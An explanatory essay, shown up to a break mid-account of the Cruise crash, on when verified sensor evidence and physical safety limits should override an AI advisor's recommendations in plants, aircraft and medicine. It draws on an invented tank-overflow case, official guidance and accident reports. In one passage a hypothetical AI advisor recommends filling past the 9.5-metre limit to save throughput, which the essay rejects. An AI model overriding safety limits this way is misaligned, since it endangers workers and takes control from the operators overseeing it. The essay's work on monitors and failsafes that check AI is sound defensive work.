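# When verified evidence or physical safety limits should override an AI's recommendation

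## What the conflict is and why a rule is needed

Operators of factories, waterworks, power stations and hospitals have begun to use artificial intelligence to recommend actions on physical equipment, such as opening a valve or changing a dose. Sometimes a recommendation contradicts instrument readings or would take the equipment past a point where engineers expect harm. A precedence rule settles such cases by determining in advance which of two conflicting bases for action prevails. Aviation, nuclear power, road vehicles, buildings and medicine all had such rules long before anyone connected a language model to a control room.

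In an invented case, a chemical storage tank is ten metres tall, and its designers set a maximum level of 9.5 metres, above which liquid can escape through the vent. Two level sensors read 9.2 and 9.3 metres, and both readings are rising by five centimetres a minute. An AI system that advises the control room recommends that filling continue. It estimates a steady level of 6 metres because it relies on the plant's log, which shows the outlet valve open and liquid leaving as fast as it arrives. A worker closed that valve 65 minutes ago and forgot to record it.

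The operator can act on model output, verified evidence or a physical safety limit. Model output is whatever the AI produces, which here is an estimate (6 metres) and a recommendation (keep filling). Verified evidence is a reading, record or finding that has passed stated checks on its source, age, plausibility and independence. The two sensor readings can qualify, but the log entry cannot because nobody has compared it with the valve. A physical safety limit is a bound on a physical quantity, such as pressure, speed, distance or dose, beyond which people should expect harm. For this tank, the limit is 9.5 metres.

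The 9.5-metre limit can stop a pump only after a person or device compares it with a measured level, because the limit itself does not show how full the tank is now. Even a perfectly chosen limit is therefore useless if the sensor is broken.

### Three ways the bases can collide

In the case described, the conflict between the AI and the evidence is about a fact. The level is near either 6 metres or 9.25, and a person with a torch and a sight glass could find out which. A factual disagreement needs a rule only when the two figures would lead to different actions. If the sensors showed 3 metres and the AI estimated 4, filling would be safe on either figure, and the operator could sort out the discrepancy later.

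Suppose instead that the AI accepts the sensors' correct reading of 9.3 metres but still recommends filling to 9.7, because a delivery lorry is waiting and the designers probably left some margin. Nobody now disputes the level, so measuring it again won't help. The proposed action would break a limit, and the question is whether an adviser may use up the safety margin to gain throughput. The AI could be right about the margin, but the time to argue that a limit is too cautious is during a design review, with the drawings available, rather than while the pump is running.

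The hardest conflict is between two pieces of evidence, with the AI playing little or no part. Suppose one sensor reads 9.3 metres and the other reads 6.1. A rule that places verified evidence above model output can't settle this, because both readings are evidence. The AI's estimate of 6 metres favours the lower reading, but that agreement adds nothing if the AI takes its data from the same sensor. Here it would be misleading, because the estimate rests on a false log entry. Engineers handle this situation mainly with sensor voting, which needs at least three instruments to produce a majority.

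Two limits can conflict in the same way. Closing the inlet quickly protects the tank but may send a pressure surge back up the supply pipe, which has its own limit, so stopping the flow can also be hazardous. Ranking limits above AI advice doesn't resolve this conflict either. Whoever writes the rule has to decide which limit gives way, or find an action that respects both, such as closing the valve slowly or diverting the flow to another tank. That requires knowledge of the particular plant, which a general principle about AI cannot supply.

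### Why the rule comes before the conflict

The tank example shows most plainly why a rule is needed. With the level at 9.3 metres and rising by 0.05 metres a minute, the tank will reach its limit in (9.5 − 9.3) / 0.05 = 4 minutes. On the lower reading, it will take 6 minutes. On the AI's estimate, there is no deadline, so an operator who doesn't know which source to trust also doesn't know how long they have to decide. Until someone acts, the operation continues as the AI recommended, so delay has the same effect as following the recommendation.

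In December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) led the writing. Operational technology means programmable systems that act on the physical world or manage devices that do, from a pump controller to a building's fire controls. The agencies urge caution with AI that directly influences control, because problems can grow before operators notice them. They also warn that AI may be too slow for the strict timing some plants need.

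People also defer to advice that has usually been right. An operator who has followed the AI through two hundred uneventful fills has a sensible reason to follow it through the next one, but this habit is most dangerous when the AI is wrong. According to the agencies, staff who rely heavily on AI miss safety-critical information when the AI misses it, and they lose the skill of running equipment by hand. Language models can also produce false statements that look plausible. Asking the system to explain itself is a partial remedy at best, partly because four minutes leaves little time to check the explanation. The agencies recommend that operators request explanations, but they also call it an open question whether current explanation tools are adequate for operational technology.

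A rule also clarifies who is responsible. Without one, an operator may have to justify the lost production after stopping the pump, or the spill after letting it run. With a rule, the people who wrote it are responsible for its content, and anyone who departs from it is responsible for that decision. An identifiable person is then responsible for each override, an action by which a person or system replaces a command that would otherwise take effect. The agencies ask plants to define roles clearly for much the same reason, to prevent confusion and disputes over liability after an incident. They state that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety, their term for the physical safety of the plant.

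A real objection is that a fixed rule will sometimes reject good advice. For example, foam on the liquid might make both level sensors give false readings at once. This would be a common-cause failure, in which one cause makes several supposedly independent parts fail together. The AI's figure of 6 metres could then be correct, and stopping the pump would be a false intervention, which is the rejection of a command that would have been safe.

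Whether that price is worth paying depends on the costs. Let *p* be the probability that the sensors are wrong and filling is safe, *S* the cost of a needless stop, and *H* the cost of an overflow. If an overflow is certain whenever the sensors are right and filling continues, stopping is the better choice whenever

(1 − *p*) × *H* > *p* × *S*, which is the same as *p* < *H* / (*H* + *S*).

If an overflow is a hundred times as bad as a needless stop, the operator should keep filling only when *p* exceeds 100/101, or about 99 per cent. If the two were equally bad, the threshold would fall to one half. The case for a cautious rule is therefore strong for this tank, but it must be reassessed for equipment that is dangerous to stop.

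### Why checking counts for more than cleverness

The value of *p* in the inequality has to come from a record of how each source behaves, which most plants have for their sensors but not for the AI. If the AI supplies the value, the rule is worthless, because a system that has misjudged the level may also misjudge how likely the sensors are to have failed.

A level sensor is far less capable than a modern AI model, but a technician can compare its reading with a dipstick, count its failures over ten years and list the ways it fails. AI advice is harder to check in these ways. Developers usually build randomness into language models, as CISA and ASD's ACSC note, so the same question may get different answers. Models also lose accuracy when the plant changes in ways their training data did not cover. Their errors can be hard to diagnose because it can be difficult to trace how a model reached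 a given output.

The AI's good average record doesn't show that its recommendation is safe when the tank is nearly full and the outlet is shut. That is the case that matters, and the two hundred uneventful fills may not include it. The agencies mention that safety-related edge cases are hard to capture in industrial data, which is as much a problem for testing a model as for training it.

The AI is still useful in a dispute. It can combine more sources than an operator can watch, and it may detect that a reading has been suspiciously flat all night. Such a warning is a good reason to send someone to check, or to stop filling while they do. But even cautious advice can do harm. The agencies warn that false alarms from AI can cause needless downtime and distract operators into further mistakes.

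The usual ranking therefore does not divide machines into AI and everything else. The agencies classify fixed logic routines, and some of the systems that shut plants down in an emergency, as AI that does not use machine learning. Plants have trusted such equipment for decades because engineers could specify and test it. By the same reasoning, a sensor that nobody has calibrated for five years should rank lower, and a learned model that has passed demanding tests within a narrow range of conditions might rank higher.

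### What official guidance settles

Because AI may not be dependable enough to make critical industrial decisions alone and can fabricate information, the December 2025 guidance states that systems such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. This warning is hedged and does not cover all AI. The agencies expect predictive machine-learning models to run close to the equipment, on tasks such as spotting anomalies, while language models typically run in the business systems above. An AI that advises the tank's operator operates in the supervisory layer between them, where the agencies accept AI recommendations as support for a human decision.

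To catch bad output, the agencies advise plants to train staff to check it against alternative sources, such as vibration and temperature sensors, voltage readings and the human senses. In the tank case, staff could look at the sight glass or feel the outlet pipe for flow. Either check would expose the false log entry because it doesn't depend on the log. Staff should also know in advance what to do when the output proves invalid. Where AI actively changes control logic, the agencies also propose that safety thresholds or alternative sensor readings should trigger human intervention.

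The agencies also tell operators to set thresholds for defaulting to non-AI systems, for instance when the AI's output falls below performance and safety requirements. Every process that uses AI should have a failsafe that returns it to conventional automation or manual control. This failsafe needs a backup function, which is a simpler, trusted controller or procedure that takes over when the AI's command is rejected. It also needs a safe state, which is a condition of the equipment in which the hazard is absent or acceptably small. For the tank, the safe state is a closed inlet and a level below 9.5 metres, provided the supply pipe can withstand the closure. The agencies leave the threshold values to each plant and do not specify what kind of device should make the switch. One established design is runtime assurance, in which a trusted monitor watches the AI's commands and replaces or corrects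 them when needed.

The guidance seems to put sensor evidence ahead of AI output when the two disagree about a fact, because the agencies tell operators to validate AI output against sensors and never suggest the reverse. It does not give a full ranking. It leaves open what operators should do when the alternative sensor contradicts the main one, and which of two conflicting limits should give way. The guidance is also voluntary, and its disclaimer leaves existing legal duties unchanged, so a plant with a legally binding maximum level is still bound by it, whatever its AI policy.

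Later official work has mostly not addressed this gap. In April 2026, Raymond Sheh and Martin Stanley of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a plan to extend the institute's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* with a profile for critical infrastructure. Their concept note lists predictable behaviour, gradual degradation and fail-safe operation among the sector's stringent requirements, and gives "deterministic fail-safe controllers" as a feature that can make robots and vehicles more trustworthy. It does not specify whether these controllers should take priority over the AI they would work alongside. In May, CISA (2026) and five partner agencies released guidance on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own initiative. The guidance mainly concerns security, and the law firm A&O Shearman summarises its approach to deployment as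 gradual, beginning with lower-risk tasks. In September, NIST published a draft revision of its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026), with comments open until 30 November. The institute's list of the main changes includes new sectors and network monitoring but does not mention AI.

Staff who fall back to manual control may not be able to sustain it for long. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published in November 2026 by the OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, cites a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. The IT Nerd (2026) reports that only 15 per cent of respondents thought their organisations could fully sustain manual operations for longer than 48 hours. This limit hardly matters for the tank, since closing a valve by hand takes a minute, but it matters a great deal for a water network that has to run all week. A rule that names "manual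 operation" as its fallback should therefore also state how long staff can sustain it.

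## Deciding what counts as verified evidence

A rule that ranks verified evidence above an AI's recommendation depends on what the plant accepts as verified. At the tank, the test has to accept the two level sensors and reject the false log entry. The plant can make most of these decisions by checking six things: whether the source is known, whether the instrument is calibrated, how old the reading is, whether its value and rate of change are plausible, whether independent sources agree with it, and whether it is protected from tampering.

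### Six checks and their blind spots

Checking the source means establishing which instrument or person produced a figure and how it reached the screen. The sensors pass this check because an engineer can trace the cable from the control room to a numbered device on the tank. The log entry has an author and a time, but nobody can show that the author looked at the valve. A known source can still be broken, or its readings can be mislabeled. In one of the accidents below, a computer probably sent out the value of one quantity labeled as another.

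Calibration compares an instrument with a trusted standard, such as a dipstick, across the range that matters. A match at two metres is little evidence that a reading of 9.3 metres is accurate. Calibration also shows only how the instrument performed on the day of the test, and it can miss faults that the test isn't able to detect. FlightGlobal's *Latent flaw missed in Transavia 737 angle-of-attack sensor* reports that an overnight technical check on a Boeing 737-800 missed a hidden sensor flaw, and that the aircraft had two successive incidents of unreliable air data.

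The faster a quantity can change, the more recent a reading must be to count as verified evidence. The tank's level rises five centimetres a minute and is only 20 centimetres below the limit, so a ten-minute-old reading could be 50 centimetres too low. A reading less than a minute old is too low by five centimetres at most. But a recent timestamp shows only when the sensor sent the message, and the sensor may have been stuck on the same value for an hour.

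A plausible level lies between zero and ten metres, the height of the tank, and rises no faster than the pump can fill it. A jump of three metres in a minute is a fault. Engineers should take these bounds from the physics of the plant, such as the pump's maximum output, because bounds taken from past data may reject true readings in an emergency, when the plant does something it has never done before. The check misses any false reading within these bounds, including one that never changes, so a separate alarm should sound when a reading stays flat while the pump is running.

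Agreement between sources counts only if they can't fail for the same reason. Two sensors from one production batch, on one power supply, set up by one technician on one afternoon, can fail together in many ways. An instrument that measures something else is a better check on a level sensor. A flow meter on the outlet pipe would have shown no flow for 65 minutes. At five centimetres a minute, that raises the level 3.25 metres, from its steady six metres to 9.25, which is between the two sensor readings. The crew of the Transavia 737 also compared instruments. According to the French accident investigator, BEA, an alert on take-off warned them that their airspeed readings disagreed, and they saw that the right-hand display was wrong because the left-hand display and the standby instrument matched.

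Seals and restricted access protect a reading on its way to the control room, as do cryptographic signatures, which reveal whether anyone has altered the reading. Checking that a reading is plausible doesn't stop an attacker, who can send false readings that look normal. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, replayed recorded normal readings while it changed the speed of Iranian centrifuges. A signature that covers the time of the reading would expose a simple replay, but a faulty sensor's false readings would still carry a valid signature.

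Evidence that fails a check may still be useful, and the right response depends on the check.

| Check | A failure at the tank | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Source | A level appears on the screen with no instrument named | Leave it out until someone has traced it |
| Calibration | The last dipstick comparison is five years old | Treat the reading as a warning and compare it with the sight glass now |
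| Age | The latest reading is ten minutes old | Request a new one, and meanwhile add the 50 centimetres the level could have gained |
| Value and rate | One sensor jumps three metres in a minute | Reject it, tell the operator, and keep it out until a technician has examined it |
| Agreement | One sensor reads 9.3 metres, the other 6.1 | Consult a third instrument, and until then assume the more dangerous level |
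| Tampering | A signature does not match its message | Distrust everything that came by the same route and read a gauge at the tank |

None of these failures makes the AI's figure verified evidence. If both level sensors fail, the AI's figure of six metres is still an unverified estimate, and the level is unknown. An unverified reading near the limit may still be reason enough to stop the pump if stopping causes little disruption.

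### Voting and middle values

There are two ways to resolve a disagreement among three instruments. One is two-out-of-three voting, which suits yes-or-no decisions. If the tank had three switches set to trip at 9.4 metres, the pump would stop when any two of them tripped. A single faulty switch could then neither stop the pump by sticking in the tripped position nor keep it running by failing to trip.

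Middle-value selection does the same for numbers. A computer sorts the three readings and uses the middle one. If the readings are 6.1, 9.2 and 9.3 metres, it uses 9.2, whereas the average would be 8.2, a metre too low. If one sensor is faulty, the middle value still stays within the range of the two good readings, so nobody needs to know which sensor has failed.

Engineers protect computers by the same method. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, describes triple modular redundancy, in which three channels perform the same calculation and a voter chooses the output. Daniels, a safety-critical software engineer, worked on the Airbus A380's landing-gear software, which kept three copies of every critical value, one with every bit inverted. If a stray particle corrupted one copy, the software could restore it from the others.

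All of these methods trust the majority. If two sensors fail in the same way, the system will reject the one that is right.

### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 with 303 passengers and 12 crew was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet. The final report of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), *In-flight upset* (2011), traces the accident that followed to one of three units that supply the aircraft's computers with air and motion data. The unit began to send brief false values, or spikes. Two minutes later, the flight computers pushed the nose down hard enough to throw almost everyone not strapped in against the ceiling. At least 110 passengers and nine crew were injured, 12 of them seriously. A weaker pitch-down followed within three minutes, and the crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia.

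The computers were enforcing a physical safety limit. Angle of attack is the angle at which a wing meets the oncoming air. If it grows too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. When the measured angle passes a threshold, the A330's computers lower the nose to prevent a stall. The limit was sound, but the computers applied it to a false measurement. For about 1.8 seconds, the pilots' controls had no effect on the aircraft's pitch.

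According to the ATSB, the computers compared the three units with each other 25 times a second. If one unit's value stayed too far from the middle value for more than a second, the computers ignored the relevant part of that unit for the rest of the flight, without telling the crew. For most quantities, they also used the middle value in their calculations.

The designers made an exception for angle of attack. One sensor is on the left of the fuselage and two are close together on the right, so when the aircraft slips sideways, both right-hand sensors can be wrong at once and outvote a correct sensor on the left. To avoid this common-cause failure, they used the average of sensor 1, on the left, and sensor 2, on the right.

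To protect that average from bad values, the computers kept using the last good result for 1.2 seconds if either sensor strayed from the middle value. They then accepted the current average once, without first comparing the three sensors or applying the usual limit on how fast the average could change. On flight 72, a spike shorter than a second started this waiting period but ended too soon for the computers to reject the unit. Another spike was present when the 1.2 seconds ran out. The false value was 50.6 degrees and the true one 2.3, so the computers used an average of about 26 degrees. They moved the elevators, the tail surfaces that control pitch, ten degrees towards nose-down. The middle value would have stayed close to the true angle.

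The faulty unit labelled the spikes as valid data, and its self-tests could not detect this kind of error. Testing was also unlikely to reveal the fault by chance, since ATSB knows of only three occurrences in over 128 million hours of operation, and only one pitched an aircraft down. Someone would have had to anticipate the pattern, but ATSB (2011) found that the manufacturer's safety assessment had not fully considered frequent spikes from one unit.

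ATSB's *Angle or attack processing algorithm* records that Airbus removed the 1.2-second hold and added a check that excludes a unit whose angle-of-attack values keep oscillating. Until the new software was ready, pilots had instructions to switch off any unit that showed the associated fault. The same precaution suits the tank, whose software should count how often a sensor gives bad readings as well as how long they last, because a timer alone will miss a fault that clears within a second.

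### Two frozen sensors near Perpignan

The A330's designers had also considered what would happen if two units drifted to similar wrong values at once: the computers would reject the correct unit and use the other two. The designers judged such a double failure "extremely improbable", a certification term for less than one chance in a billion per flight hour. Seven weeks after the Qantas accident, ice held two sensors at nearly the same false value on an A320, a smaller Airbus.

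XL Airways Germany was about to return an aircraft to its owner, Air New Zealand. On 24 November 2008, workers at Perpignan, France, rinsed dust off the fuselage without covering the angle-of-attack sensors, and water entered two of them. Three days later, seven people took off on a check flight, and the water froze during the cruise. According to BEA's findings, which Albright (2016) reproduces on a website for pilots, the two sensors stuck at angles of 4.2 and 3.8 degrees until the end of the flight.

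No alarm alerted the crew to the frozen sensors. The readings came from known instruments, had current timestamps, were normal for cruising flight and agreed to within half a degree. The maintenance workshop had released the aircraft to service that day.

The crew's list included a check of the aircraft's stall protection, which pilots test by slowing down until it takes over. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the Airbus manual requires at least 10,000 feet of altitude for the exercise, but the crew improvised it at about 4,000. The captain let the speed fall and waited for the protection, which depended on the frozen sensors. At 99 knots, the third sensor, which still worked, set off the stall warning. By then the automatic trim had moved the tailplane fully nose-up, and when the captain applied full thrust, the nose rose out of control. The recording ends 62 seconds after the warning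 began, and nobody survived the crash.

One comparison on board did expose the fault. A computer estimated the aircraft's weight from its angle of attack, and another calculated it from the take-off weight and the fuel burned. When the results diverged, a cockpit screen displayed the message CHECK GW (gross weight), but the crew missed it. Like the flow meter on the tank, the second calculation provided an independent check. Ice in a sensor doesn't affect fuel consumption, so the comparison could detect the fault, but it needed an alarm that someone would notice to be useful.

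Frozen sensors can also trigger a protection when it isn't needed. Germany's accident investigator, the BFU, describes one case in its *Interim Report* (2015). On 5 November 2014, an Airbus A321 with 109 people aboard was climbing from Bilbao when two sensors froze at angles between four and five degrees. The protection starts at a lower angle as the aircraft gains speed, and that threshold dropped below the frozen value. When the co-pilot disengaged the autopilot, the computers pushed the nose down until the aircraft was losing 4,000 feet a minute. They then rejected the third sensor, the only correct one, because it differed from the other two.

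The commander stopped the descent by pulling the stick fully back, and the crew had to keep back pressure on it for almost an hour. Technicians on the ground received the three sensor values by data link and suggested that the two agreeing sensors had frozen. The crew switched off one of the two affected units, and the aircraft flew normally again. The readings from those two sensors had been flat for more than six minutes before the descent, so an alarm for unchanging values might have caught the problem in time.

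Plants can reduce common-cause failures by using different types of sensor, mounting them in different places and never letting one person service them all on the same day. Because nobody can show that every shared cause is gone, the rule should count agreement between similar instruments as good evidence but not as proof.

### One source, and data that go wrong later

On Boeing's 737 MAX, an automatic system called MCAS originally took the angle of attack from only one of the aircraft's two sensors at a time, without comparing them. False high readings made it push the nose down repeatedly, and crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 killed 346 people. Boeing's revised software compares both sensors and keeps MCAS inactive if they differ too much. With only two sensors, the software can detect a disagreement but usually can't determine which sensor is wrong.

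A correct reading can also be corrupted after it leaves the instrument. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 pitched down in cruise and lost about 100 feet, leaving 22 people with minor injuries, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes US accident records. The pitch-down lasted four to five seconds and probably happened during a switch between flight-control computers, according to BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*. Four weeks later, Airbus (2025) said that intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the flight controls, and asked airlines to act immediately on a significant number of aircraft.

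Official sources confirm the recall and the weakness, but not yet the full cause of the incident. The European aviation regulator, EASA, attributes the weakness to a software update in one of the onboard computers. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive* (2026), issued in July, calls that computer's malfunction only a "possible contributing factor", and US investigators have not finished their work. Daniels suspects that the update added functions that the other channels did not cross-check, but calls this a guess. A check at the sensor will not detect this kind of corruption, so a plant can guard against it by repeating its checks where equipment uses the data.

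### What agreement is worth at the tank

Suppose that each of the tank's level sensors is wrong 1 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong together with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 time in 10,000. Now suppose that a tenth of each sensor's faults come from a cause that affects both. The shared faults alone have a probability of 0.001, and the remaining faults coincide with a probability of about 0.009², so the total is

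0.001 + 0.009² = 0.00108, or about 1 in 925.

Sharing a tenth of the faults makes a joint error nearly eleven times as likely.

When the two sensors agree with each other and contradict the AI, either the sensors are right and the AI is wrong, or the reverse. If the AI errs 2 per cent of the time, the odds in favour of the sensors are

(0.981 × 0.02) / (0.00108 × 0.98) ≈ 18.5,

or about 19 to 1. Here 0.981 is the probability that both sensors are right. If the AI errs only 0.1 per cent of the time, the same calculation gives 0.9 to 1, which is roughly even.

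| AI's error rate | Odds for the sensors, independent faults | Odds for the sensors, a tenth of faults shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 200 to 1 | 19 to 1 |
| 0.1% | 10 to 1 | 0.9 to 1 |

The calculation assumes that two wrong sensors always agree with each other. This favours the AI, since independent faults would rarely produce matching numbers, but the effect is small. If only shared faults produced agreement, the odds of 19 to 1 would become 20 to 1. A more important assumption is that the AI's errors are unrelated to the sensors' errors. If the AI takes its level from the same sensors, the formula does not apply.

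The AI's error rate must also be the rate for this situation, not its average. An AI that is wrong 2 per cent of the time overall might be wrong 20 per cent of the time when somebody has closed a valve without recording it. The odds that the sensors are right would then exceed 200 to 1.

With the better AI, the probability that the sensors are wrong is about 52 per cent. That is too low to justify filling, because the earlier comparison of consequences set the threshold at 99 per cent. To pass that threshold, testing would have to show that the AI errs less than about once in 90,000 cases like this one.

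The same arithmetic can guide spending on sensors. Halving both sensors' error rates, while a tenth of their faults remain shared, raises the odds against the AI with the 2 per cent error rate from 19 to 1 to about 39 to 1. Replacing one sensor with a different type instead, so that only a hundredth of faults are shared, raises the odds to about 100 to 1. A third sensor of the same type would resolve most disagreements between the first two, which occur nearly 2 per cent of the time. But if the shared faults affected all three, the majority would still be wrong about 1 time in 800.

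### Guidelines, records and logs

A document can be authentic and still be out of date or about something else. EASA's July 2026 directive on the A320 computers replaced an emergency directive from November 2025 and widened the range of acceptable replacement parts. A mechanic who still has the November text has a genuine official document, but its parts list is obsolete. Verification should therefore include checking that a document is current, preferably in the issuer's own register, because an old document rarely shows that it has been replaced.

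Verifying a document also means checking that it fits the case. A guideline's dose for adults with healthy kidneys is poor evidence of the right dose for a patient whose kidneys are failing. Copies can also omit the conditions that made the original safe. Air New Zealand took its programme for the Perpignan flight from an Airbus manual but did not exactly reproduce the manual's altitude range for the low-speed check. Sometimes no document fits, as when the A321 crew searched their handbook and found no procedure for an aircraft that kept pushing its nose down.

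*Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how outdated cancer guidelines mislead language models. A model that uses old rules may assign a lung tumour to the wrong stage, which changes the treatment plan. It may also recommend a treatment that newer guidelines no longer support. The outdated advice is harder to spot when the model cites evidence that was valid under the earlier standard.

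Records and logs contain what somebody wrote down about a patient or a machine, and they can go out of date if nobody updates them. The tank's log shows the outlet open only because nobody recorded closing it. A positive entry, such as "outlet closed at 14.05, seen by the operator", is much stronger evidence than a missing entry, which is weak, but it should still count only for a limited time. For anything that a person can change in a minute, the plant should prefer a direct reading, such as one from a position switch on the valve, to the log.

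### Whether language models follow the evidence

Many conflicts would disappear if an AI changed its recommendation when shown the sensor readings, but older language models often did not. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026), a study of how models respond to statements of belief, cites a 2021 experiment by Longpre and colleagues in which models kept to memorised facts when the supplied text contradicted them.

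Newer models follow the supplied text far more often. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), models first answered factual questions from memory, such as who directed a certain film. They then got each question again with a sentence that contradicted their answer. When the conversation didn't include their earlier answer, the models adopted the contradicting one at least 95 per cent of the time in nearly every test. When it did, the rate fell to 85.1 per cent for Claude and 84.0 per cent for GPT-5.5.

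The supplied sentences were distractors that gave wrong answers, so these rates are bad news. A model that accepts a false sentence about a film may well accept a false log entry about a valve, which is the mistake the AI at the tank made. Still, the experiment suggests a simple precaution, which is to give the AI the verified readings before it makes a recommendation rather than afterwards. The percentages may not carry over to plant data, which is very different from film trivia.

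Models do worse when the supplied evidence conflicts with itself, such as when one sensor reads 9.3 metres and another reads 6.1. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, tested seven models on such contradictions. The models resolved them poorly and consistently favoured whichever evidence came earlier. *MillStone* (2025) describes an older experiment by Su and colleagues in which larger models favoured later evidence. Either bias is a defect, because the order in which a computer lists two sensors has nothing to do with which one works.

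Yang and colleagues also found signs inside the models that the models detect a conflict even when they fail to resolve it. The researchers propose adjusting the models' internal activity to make better use of all the evidence. That may be hard to do reliably. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) cites research showing that network components favouring memory and those favouring supplied text can switch roles when the conflict changes slightly.

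Medical studies give models the harder task of working out what new evidence changes. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) gave models an earlier clinical recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline, each with its year, and an explicit instruction to revise the recommendation. Other conditions left out the new evidence, or both the evidence and the old recommendation. The failures in the title therefore concern models that had been given the newer evidence.

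*CLEAR* (2026) proposes making such disagreements visible with software that produces separate answers from the model's memory, a curated local collection and a live search before weighing them against each other. Search can still return irrelevant or poor material, so someone has to check the sources. Following the supplied text can't be the only goal either, because a model that follows every document will also follow dangerous ones. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) studies this tension in models given counterfactual medical evidence.

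A plant therefore can't rely on the AI to apply the precedence rule to its own recommendations. Showing it the readings may improve its recommendation, but something outside the model has to compare that recommendation with the evidence.

### When an AI's output can itself count

Suppose the plant points a camera at the tank's sight glass and uses a vision model to convert each picture into a level reading. The model serves as an instrument, so its output can count as verified if it passes an instrument's checks. Its source is a particular version of the software, so an update makes it a new instrument that needs new calibration. The A320 recall shows how much one update can change. Staff should calibrate the model at night, with dirt on the glass and with the level close to 9.5 metres, because the plant will depend on it in those conditions. The system should also store each picture so that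 a person can repeat the reading.

AI systems can give very different measurements of the same thing. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) asked models to write text from data records about Czech and Slovak local facts, some deliberately false, and used other models to score the results from 1 to 5. With Kimi K3 as the judge, false records lowered the score by only 0.05 points. With DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, the drop was three to four times as large. The researchers relied on Kimi K3 because it agreed better with human annotators, which is what calibration means here. Without the human scores, they would have had no good reason to prefer either judge's result.

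Two copies of a model looking at the same picture are not independent, so they count as one source. The same is true of two different models that rely on the same faulty log. A language model's summary of a maintenance record is not a new source either, and it can omit, change or add facts even when it reads well. The record itself is the evidence, and the summary should point to the exact entry.

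A recommendation such as "keep filling the tank" can never count as verified evidence, because it is a judgement about what to do rather than a finding about the tank. But people can check the factual claims behind it. If the AI states that the outlet valve is open, a worker can go and look, and what the worker sees becomes the evidence. The AI's stated confidence adds nothing unless someone has compared such statements of confidence with actual results in similar conditions.

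If the camera system read 9.25 metres while the advisory AI still estimated six, the plant would have two conflicting AI outputs. Only the camera's reading would count as verified, even if the advisory AI were a much more capable model.

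## Deciding which action is safer

Even with good readings of how full the tank is, the operator still has to decide what to do. At 9.3 metres, closing the inlet protects workers near the vent from escaping liquid and seems better than letting the pump run. But the pressure surge from a sudden closure might put a crew repairing the supply pipe in more danger than an overflow would. If the liquid hardens when it stops moving, a closure that is safe for an hour could block the pipe by evening. If the operator can divert the flow to a second tank, that may be better than closing the inlet.

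A rule that calls an action "safer" is therefore incomplete until it states for whom, against which hazard, over what period, and compared with what alternative. For the tank, a full statement might be that, for the next two hours, closing the inlet over 30 seconds exposes everyone on site to less risk from both overflow and pipe surge than continuing to fill. An engineer can check that claim and may find it wrong, which nobody can do with "stop the pump, to be safe". An AI's recommendation needs the same four details, since a model can call almost any action safe.

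### Equipment that can stop and equipment that must keep working

The tank, a lathe and a robot arm in a cage can all stop, so a rule for such equipment can use "off" as its safe state. For an aircraft in cruise, the nearest safe state is on a runway that may be an hour away, and everything that keeps it flying has to keep working until then. The A321 crew who left Bilbao with frozen sensors, for example, regained normal control by switching off one data unit and leaving the rest on.

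A ventilator that breathes for a patient can't stop for more than a very short time. If an AI recommends a pressure that would injure the lungs, the arbiter, the part that decides which command reaches the machine, should keep the machine running and sound an alarm. It can hold the pressure at the safety limit or return to the last settings a clinician approved. If the machine itself fails, a nurse can squeeze air into the patient's lungs from a bag. Equipment like this needs a fallback that does the same job and is ready in advance.

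Much equipment falls between these cases because it can stop safely only for a while or only in certain places. A water network can pause its pumps until the reservoirs run low. A driverless car can stand at the kerb all day and in a traffic lane for a few minutes, but not on a railway crossing. A rule that names a safe state should therefore specify where and for how long that state is safe.

Sometimes a single part has two opposite safe positions. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives an example in its guidance on digital control rooms, *Highly-Integrated Control Rooms—Communications Issues* (2009): an isolation valve in an auxiliary feedwater line, the backup water supply that helps carry heat away from a reactor when the main supply fails. The valve must be open to let that water through. But the pipe also passes through the containment building, the shell that holds in radioactive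 material, and in other circumstances the valve must close to seal the building. The NRC concludes that such a valve has no universal "safe state".

This complicates the NRC's ranking, which puts commands that move equipment to its safe state above all others. NRC staff think digital engineers can't settle the priority for this valve alone, because it depends on how the plant works. They expect the applicant to explain the proposed ranking in detail, and the reviewer to pass it to experts on the systems concerned. The applicant should also show that the plant's safety analysis covers a valve that fails or moves at the wrong time. Designers have to list the circumstances and set a valve position for each, using measurements that count as verified evidence. An AI's recommendation to close the valve "as a precaution" is incomplete unless it accounts for the state of the reactor, which determines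 whether closing the valve is safer.

### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, crossed Market Street in San Francisco beside a Nissan with a human driver. A woman who was crossing against the pedestrian signal had stopped in the Nissan's lane. The Nissan hit her at about 22 miles per hour and threw her into the path of the taxi, which struck her at 18.6 miles per hour and ran over her with its left front wheel. The taxi stopped 1.8 seconds after it hit her.

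About a twentieth of a second later, it moved off again with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 miles per hour, before it stopped.

The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed these events in an analysis that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. After a collision, the taxi's software estimated what the car had hit, where and how hard, and then selected a response. It located the impact using tracking data from the moment before. The woman was so low and so close to the bumper that the laser sensors could detect only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane, so the software recorded a side impact. It would have selected an emergency stop for a frontal impact, but for this one it selected pulling over in the outermost lane.

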